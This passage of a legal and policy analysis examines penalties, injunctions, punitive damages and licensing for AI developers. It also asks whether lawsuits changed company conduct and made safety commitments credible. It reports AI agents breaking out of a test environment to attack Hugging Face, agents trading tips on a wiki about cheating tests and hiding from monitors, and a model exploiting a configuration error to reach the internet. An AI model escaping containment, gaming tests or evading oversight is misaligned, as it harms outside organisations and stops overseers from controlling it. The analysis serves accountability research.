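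Counting users makes each total 12,500 times larger. The Unfair Competition Law figure rises to 5 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue and the Florida figure to 20 percent. The trillion-dollar figure for SB 53 is unrealistic because the law does not support counting users. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalises a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A developer does not commit these violations separately against each user. Even a count of 80 violations may be too high if a single missing safeguard caused several escapes.

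The EU avoids the counting problem by tying its maximum fine to turnover. On turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, almost 19 times the SB 53 figure for 80 incidents. OpenAI's actual ceiling would probably be lower, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

### How courts count violations

California's Unfair Competition Law does not define what counts as one violation, so judges decide case by case. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), prosecutors wanted to base the number of violations on the circulation of the newspapers that carried an estate agent's misleading advertisements. An appeals court calculated that one newspaper's circulation could produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each of two statutes, which it considered unconstitutional. It preferred to count at least one violation per publication, plus additional violations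 based on how many people read the advertisement or responded to it.

California's largest reported penalty of this kind was in a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for incontinence and prolapse. After a trial in 2019, a judge in San Diego found that the company had misled doctors and patients about serious risks, including chronic pain. Each misleading set of instructions, brochure or other marketing contact counted as a violation, and some counted twice because they broke both the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. The judge counted 275,195 violations in all and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

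Johnson & Johnson wanted the judge to count one violation per day instead, or to use the rate at which patients needed another operation. At $1,250 per violation, ten years of daily violations would have cost the company less than $10 million, even if each day counted as a violation of both statutes.

The appeals court upheld the judge's method in 2022 because the company had aimed its messages at well-defined groups of doctors who might use the mesh and patients who might receive it. But the court removed 33,565 violations involving sales visits, meals and health fairs, since the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said there. The remaining $302 million penalty became final in February 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to Lannon (2023), *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

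The mesh case would help California most with documents that OpenAI sent to particular customers. If the company had given 10,000 businesses a misleading description of its test controls, the maximum penalty would be $25 million for each defendant. A statement on a public website is more like the newspaper advertisement in *Olson*. The wording would not be in doubt, but the state would have to estimate how many Californians read the page or subscribed because of it.

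Neither precedent fits the claim that OpenAI's testing was unfair, because the people harmed by the attack were not an audience. A judge could count one violation for each inadequately monitored test, each organisation the agents entered, or each of the roughly 17,600 actions reported in the Hugging Face attack. Counting by action would give a maximum penalty of $44 million for each defendant.

A very large total would also face a constitutional challenge. To decide whether a fine is excessive, California courts consider the defendant's blame, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay. Johnson & Johnson's penalty passed this test partly because it was less than 0.5% of the company's $70.4 billion net worth. A $2.5 billion penalty for a statement that harmed few of its readers would be harder to defend.

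The mesh case also shows that a large penalty can deter less when it comes late and covers many years of misconduct. The company agreed in October 2012 to suspend the time limits for a suit, and the penalty became final more than ten years later. The trial judge found that the misconduct had lasted 17 years, so the fine averages about $18 million a year, which a company that size could treat as a cost of doing business.

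### Why an order can matter more than money

An injunction can take away what a company gains from a breach, so the state does not need a penalty larger than that gain. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's $50 billion annual revenue by 10 percent. An injunction that delayed its release by one month would cost the developer about $417 million in revenue, more than the mesh penalty.

California also seeks to take away any gain from the alleged conduct by requesting that OpenAI give up the profits. But OpenAI was not selling the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the state would have to work out which profits, if any, came from the unsafe tests.

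A judge who found against OpenAI could choose among several kinds of requirement. The table gives possible terms for each.

| Requirement | Possible terms | How to check compliance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | No tests of hacking ability on a network that can reach the internet | Outside engineers try to break out before testing starts | They may miss a flaw that the agents find |
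| Monitoring | Someone on duty can stop every agent; the agents cannot alter the logs | Surprise drills and inspection of the logs | People cannot follow hundreds of agents closely |
| Outside audit | A court-approved auditor reports every quarter to the judge and the attorney general | The auditor compares the company's reports with its raw records | The company knows its systems better than the auditor does |
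| Halt to testing | No further hacking tests until the auditor confirms the repairs | Records of computer use and sworn statements from staff | Useful research stops, and competitors continue |

A temporary halt has an advantage over the other requirements because the company loses money until it proves that the repairs work, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it gains from delay. A halt is easier to justify if it covers only the dangerous tests. Florida's request to stop all development of new models without independent safeguards is much broader and would also delay harmless work.

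Judges can get technical help checking compliance. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts, who could inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. A similar committee could examine a developer's test networks without publishing details that would help attackers.

### What contempt adds

Once a judge has issued an injunction, the state no longer has to prove that each repeat of the conduct is unfair or a nuisance. To prove contempt, it must show that the company knew of a clear order, could have obeyed it and wilfully disobeyed. California's courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because contempt can lead to jail.

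The fines for contempt are small. A California judge can normally impose up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act of contempt. The Unfair Competition Law allows an additional penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Violating an injunction for a year would cost about $2.2 million, which OpenAI takes in as revenue in roughly 23 minutes.

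The threat to individuals is more serious. If a person refuses to do something the order requires, a judge can jail them until they do it. This could include a manager responsible for compliance. The judge can also tighten the order if its terms prove too weak.

Federal judges can use much larger fines to force compliance. In 1988 a judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, for refusing to carry out a housing desegregation order. The fine started at $100 and doubled every day. The city council gave in as the fine approached $1 million a day. A fine that grows this way will eventually exceed any gain from disobedience, but California's limits would prevent a state judge from imposing one under the contempt statute.

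### Why judges hesitate to supervise

The judge who fined Johnson & Johnson $344 million refused to issue an injunction. The company had already corrected many of its statements, and a separate order in a case involving 42 states required further changes. The judge also feared that the company would withdraw its products from California, where more than 70 doctors had written in support of them. An injunction might also have forced the company to change its labels before the federal regulator approved the new wording.

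OpenAI could make similar arguments. It says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, and it could warn that a strict order would slow research that helps defend against hackers. The conflict with federal regulation is less of a problem for California, because no binding federal rule specifies how a developer must test its models.

Judges also worry about taking over a regulator's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear an Unfair Competition Law case about nursing home staffing. The judge would have had to work out staffing requirements for many different homes and then monitor them, a job better suited to the state's health department. Tests of AI agents are at least as technical, and they change faster. But California has no agency that approves or inspects those tests, so nobody will do the job if a judge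 leaves it to a regulator.

### Punitive damages for near-catastrophes

Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses so that courts can penalize a developer before a disaster, because afterwards the developer might be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is:

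0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer would pay for the risk it took, even though the catastrophe did not happen.

Under existing law, plaintiffs seeking punitive damages usually have to prove malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks they are unlikely to prove either in most AI cases. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, because the damages are meant to correct weak deterrence and a company that was only careless may need deterring too.

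The constitutional limits are a bigger obstacle because a legislature cannot remove them. The $2 billion in punitive damages in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court has said that the ratio should rarely reach ten. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when judging how badly the company behaved. Most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. A civil penalty for creating the risk might avoid this problem, since the government would be suing on behalf of the public, but it would still be subject to the ban on excessive fines.

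The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the jury put the risk at 0.02 percent, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2 percent they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did before release because it has seen how the system failed. That is true, but a jury that has just heard how an AI deceived people may also overestimate how close the disaster was.

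A developer might respond by preventing small, visible accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion. He proposes basing the award on how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk are connected, so that a company saves most by reducing both. This would help only if courts could measure the connection. If a system caused no smaller harm before a catastrophe, there would be no earlier case in which to award damages.

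Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a system only if it convinced an insurer that the system was safe enough or showed that it had the money to cover the risk itself. The rule would take effect before any accident, but it depends on insurers being able to price the risk and pay the claims. Anthropic has told investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

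### Licensing and review before release

Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its precautions are adequate before it may act, whereas in a lawsuit the government has to prove a breach afterwards. Delay then costs the developer money, so it has a reason to hand over evidence quickly. Penalties still matter for companies that operate without a licence, but that breach is relatively easy to prove.

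The two main versions cover different dangers. Mandatory pre-release review, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would keep a model off the market until officials had evaluated it. Such a review would not have covered the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, but a licence requirement for the test facility could have. American laboratories must already register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens, even if they don't plan to sell anything.

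Weil prefers liability to approval by a regulator. He argues that companies understand their models better than officials do, and that rules spread established precautions well but do little to encourage companies to find new ones. An agency could also block useful models or favour large developers that can afford the paperwork. His argument against approval is strongest for ordinary harms, because courts can compensate the victims and companies can learn from repeated cases. For a catastrophe that a company could not pay for, his approach needs either the new form of punitive damages he proposes or compulsory insurance, and neither exists yet.

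The mesh case shows two ways advance review can fail. According to the trial judge, Johnson & Johnson sold one of its implants for three years before the Food and Drug Administration discovered that it lacked the required clearance. When the agency reviewed the company's devices, it mainly checked whether each was equivalent to one already on the market. An AI regulator that compared each new model only with the previous one could similarly approve a series of small increases in capability that together created a serious danger.

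Regulatory review and liability can coexist. Johnson & Johnson argued that the agency's clearance protected it from California's claims, but the appeals court disagreed because the agency had not approved the company's statements as complete or accurate. An AI licensing law could follow the same principle by letting people sue over dangers that the developer hid from the regulator.

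## Have the cases changed what companies do and whether their commitments can be believed?

Lawsuits and regulators have probably changed how two companies treat teenage users. Their effect on how companies train and test frontier models is harder to see, because the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI strong reasons to tighten its controls anyway. It is also unclear whether legal pressure makes safety commitments more believable. Anthropic abandoned one major commitment in 2026 and kept another at considerable cost, and no court had ordered it to do either.

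### What changed, and when

A company that changes its conduct after a lawsuit may have done so for other reasons. The table grades how much credit legal pressure deserves for each change, where legal pressure means lawsuits, investigations and formal demands from officials who can sue. The credit is strong if the change came soon after a legal step, resembled what plaintiffs or officials wanted, and the company had little commercial reason to make it. The credit is weak if the company would probably have made the same change at about the same time for another reason.

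| When | Change | Legal pressure beforehand | Other likely causes | Credit to legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | The Raine suit; questions from two attorneys general | Press reports of harm; a California chatbot bill | Strong |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | The Garcia ruling and later suits; a federal inquiry | Press reports; a bill in Congress | Strong |
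| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | A letter from 15 attorneys general | The attack; a new model's hacking ability | Weak |
| September 2026 | OpenAI publishes a disclosure framework and six incident reports | The EU's reporting duty; state investigations | A Reuters report; letters from Congress | Partial |
| September to October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | State and federal investigations | A research model reached the internet | Weak |
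| November 2026 | OpenAI describes safety reviews before each stage of a model's use | Subpoenas; California's suit two days earlier | The attack; work already under way | Weak |

### Limits for teenagers

OpenAI responded to the Raine suit on the day the family filed it, 26 August 2025, with a post promising to do better at helping people "when they need it most" (Belanger, 2025, *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*). On 2 September it announced parental controls that would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*). The controls went live on 29 September.

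OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how the controls work. Once a teenager accepts a parent's invitation, ChatGPT reduces graphic content and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay on the teenager's account. Parents can also set quiet hours and turn off memory, voice and image generation. When the system detects signs of possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if it sees acute distress.

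The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls, mandatory age verification, and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods. OpenAI moved quickly on parental controls, which families had to opt into, but its September changes included neither of the other two measures. A teenager could refuse the invitation to link accounts or unlink them later, though OpenAI would notify the parent of the unlinking.

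Pressures other than the Raine lawsuit may also have led OpenAI to introduce parental controls. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) notes that the suit followed a string of reports about harmful behaviour by heavy chatbot users. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen’s Suicide* (2025) adds that regulators were paying closer attention, and that Reuters had revealed in August that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with children. California's legislature was also close to passing SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Meta was not a defendant in the Raine case, yet it restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about suicide and romance at about the same time. That suggests bad publicity and political attention might have influenced OpenAI too.

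Customer pressure is a less likely explanation for the new safeguards, since many adult users objected to them. OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware on its approach. Both were then deciding whether to object to OpenAI's restructuring, so the company had good reason to listen to them. The speed of the response suggests that the suit accounts for much of the change, but the two attorneys general probably contributed.

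Character.AI went further, announcing on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the restriction took effect on that date. The company had little commercial reason to give up part of its audience without outside pressure.

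The sources of that pressure are hard to separate. Megan Garcia's suit had survived most of a motion to dismiss in May, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened its chatbot inquiry in September. The day before the announcement, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In explaining the change, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. Legal pressure in the broad sense therefore explains the change well, but crediting the Garcia case alone would be a mistake.

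The change also works only if the company can tell who is under 18. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks, though child-safety advocates praised the decision.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI changed how it ran its research after the Hugging Face attack, before any state had sued over it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced these steps on 18 August.

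Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking. They wanted the tests stopped until OpenAI could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). OpenAI similarly kept a significant number of jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

But the letter came after OpenAI had stopped the riskiest jobs, and the company soon found another reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was developing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. By pausing, OpenAI may therefore have been keeping a voluntary promise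 even though doing so was expensive.

Politicians also applied pressure. Calcalist reported at the end of July that President Trump was "looking at controls" and that Senator Mark Warner wanted mandatory testing of advanced models. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). That may be true, but a company expecting lawsuits has a reason to present fixes as planned improvements.

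Anthropic offers a rough comparison. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but that the company saw no need for a pause. The attorneys general had written to OpenAI and not to Anthropic, which could suggest that the letter made the difference. But the incidents also differed, since OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had internet access by accident. OpenAI also had to decide what to do about Astra.

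The second pause has a clearer cause. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because its monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. California served its subpoena on 30 September, ten days after the pause began. By then OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had closed its $200 subscription to new customers while Altman discussed a wider slowdown with staff. Resignations and public warnings from former researchers added to the pressure.

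Earlier legal pressure had not led OpenAI to contain its tests properly. By mid-June 2026 the company faced Florida's suit and an investigation by a coalition of attorneys general, but the attack still happened in July. However, Florida's suit was mainly about ChatGPT, so OpenAI had little reason to connect it with internal experiments.

Another decision OpenAI made in August makes its new caution less convincing. It dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The work may continue, but outsiders can no longer identify one team responsible for it.

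### Disclosure after exposure

OpenAI widened its disclosures after journalists exposed an incident it had kept quiet. For about two months, its agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to do so.

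OpenAI said it had considered the wiki episode similar to cases it had already published, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It added that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework within weeks. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached more websites than OpenAI had described. The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent the company written questions and called for mandatory independent audits.

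OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports on model behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Employees can propose an incident for publication, but the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, so OpenAI still decides which incidents to publish.

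Press coverage best explains the timing, because OpenAI promised the framework in direct response to the Reuters story. But the law had some effect out of public view. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the episode. Nolan reports that two members of Congress asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack and received no answers.

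California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about far more losses of control than it had made public. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that companies disclose more to a regulator that can compel answers than they do voluntarily.

The outside review of the Hugging Face attack was also voluntary. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, who published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI set the terms, including which questions the researchers could investigate. The review covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Representative Greg Casar complained that "hand-picked investigators" had only six days of supervised access. Their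 report still gave the public details that OpenAI could have kept to itself.

### New rules for review

On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as an "aspirational north star". The company was therefore not yet promising to produce one.

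OpenAI published the fuller rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before people outside the company can use it. OpenAI says it trains research models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop a job. EconoTimes reports that the company held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

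California had sued two days earlier, but OpenAI could not have built these controls in that time, and it had announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules. The suit may have affected when and how OpenAI described the controls, since evidence of better safeguards would help it resist an injunction. Business customers may also have influenced OpenAI, because they have to decide whether to trust its agents with their systems.

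### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models, protection of model weights and research on risks to society. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 with a detailed rubric for each commitment, using only what the companies had made public.

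OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over 50 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places with at least 60 percent each. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero.

The scores measure visible compliance, so a company that scored zero may have protected its weights well but published nothing about it. The scores still show how little the public could verify two years after the companies made their promises. The study attributes this to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism to monitor what companies did.

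OpenAI's first place also shows the limits of this kind of score, because a company can publish more about safety than its competitors and still run a dangerous test. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment that the company had failed to monitor closely.

The outside checks of 2026 are harder to compare, because most examine only one company or one promise. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI under SB 53 concern particular model releases, and METR has reviewed one part of Anthropic's risk report. These checks go deeper than a rubric based on public statements, but they do not show whether the industry as a whole keeps its promises more often than it did in 2025.

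### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's clearest safety promises in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Other developers adopted similar language. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that companies' policies share, including commitments to halt development when dangerous capabilities arrive before adequate safeguards.

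The February 2026 version replaced the unilateral promise to pause with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now says it would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

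Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave competition as the reason. The argument is that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to study the most capable models or influence the rules. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic had hinted at it in a 2024 revision of the policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection.

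Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so it could have foreseen that their progress would test the promise. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The old policy tried to create such a moment by setting in advance the point at which the company would stop.

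On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signers want AI development to speed up, so it is unlikely that all of them object to the lost pause. The statement shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond one camp, but it does not identify a rule the company broke.

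Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, so readers can still believe what the company says about its present policy, but they have less reason to believe that it will keep a current commitment once doing so becomes difficult.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic kept two other restrictions under heavy pressure, one on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. After Anthropic refused to lift the restrictions, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a measure designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems or give an adversary access to them.

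The courts have disagreed about the government's response:

- In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked it, finding that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had punished it for its speech.
- In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label in a parallel case.
- Later rulings split as well, with a district court largely siding with Anthropic in August and a divided appeals court upholding the label in September.

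Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, Anthropic's most capable line of models.

The government reasonably argues that elected officials and the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. But that is a better reason to buy from another company than to label Anthropic a security risk.

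The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept real losses to keep some promises. No member of the public could have sued it for giving in, so the threat of liability does not explain its decision. Its reputation with staff and customers and its leaders' convictions may explain it.

The two promises may differ in how much Anthropic can achieve by acting alone. When Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for surveillance, that use of Claude stops, even if another supplier steps in. If Anthropic paused development, it would lose its place at the frontier and might do little to slow anyone else. If so, Anthropic's limits on how customers use its models deserve more trust than its promises about how fast it will build them. But one refusal is weak evidence for a general rule, especially while the dispute is still in court.

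### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The risk reports that replaced the pause are useful only if outsiders can test them. In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own aims.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is worrying because a safety claim that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable.

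The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that turned out to be so critical. But David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR rely on continued access from the companies they examine, and so have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply. He was speaking about OpenAI, but the same problem arises with any developer that can choose its reviewers.

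### More believable or just vaguer?

An outsider learns little from a promise that a company can break without penalty, because a careless company can make it as easily as a careful one. Enforcement should make promises more credible by penalizing false ones, unless it mainly leads companies to promise less. Both effects can occur at once.

OpenAI's documents offer some support for the second. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, which satisfies SB 53, it said its practices "that go beyond current legal requirements" belong in the separate Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. Anthropic also keeps its legal and voluntary policies separate, so both companies have put their more ambitious language in documents that SB 53 is less likely to cover.

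Competition and scientific uncertainty can weaken a company's promises even when lawyers are not involved. Companies wrote vague promises before any law could penalise them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the 2023 pledges were vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 revision, published before California passed SB 53, had not yet specified what OpenAI would do at the "critical" level. Anthropic removed its pause commitment from a policy it had never submitted under SB 53.

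OpenAI has also published more exact figures while under investigation. Its August statement sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitoring system detects a problem, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. However, these sentences mostly describe current practice, and they are less firm than they first appear. Fortune (2026) reported that staff who cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes must "immediately pause" the work, but OpenAI wrote that they "are expected to pause the activity". A manager who let the work continue would have broken the rule Fortune described, but could argue that OpenAI's wording allows exceptions.

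A better test would compare what each theory predicts.

| What to measure | If enforcement adds credibility | If enforcement encourages vagueness |
|---|---|---|
| Named tests, numbers and deadlines in legally binding frameworks | Companies keep them after the first penalty | Companies remove them after the first penalty |
| The gap between binding and voluntary policies | It narrows as firm promises move into the binding document | It widens |
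| Checkable promises that companies keep | The share rises and the number holds steady | The share may rise, but only because the number falls |
| What business customers and insurers ask for | They rely more on published frameworks | They demand separate contract terms |

The third measure matters most because a compliance rate alone could mislead. A company that replaces ten firm promises with one easy one can raise its rate from 60 to 100 percent while protecting people less. Researchers would have to count the promises as well as the breaches.

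Researchers can do some of this work by comparing the successive frameworks that SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Smaller frontier developers, which the Act's penalties do not cover, could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one because they also have less money and fewer safety staff. The Illinois audits should eventually add evidence about conduct inside the companies.

California has not publicly enforced SB 53 against anyone, so companies writing their frameworks have had to guess how serious the threat of a penalty is. If a court fines a developer for breaking a precise promise, the frameworks its competitors publish over the following year will be the best evidence yet of which effect is stronger.
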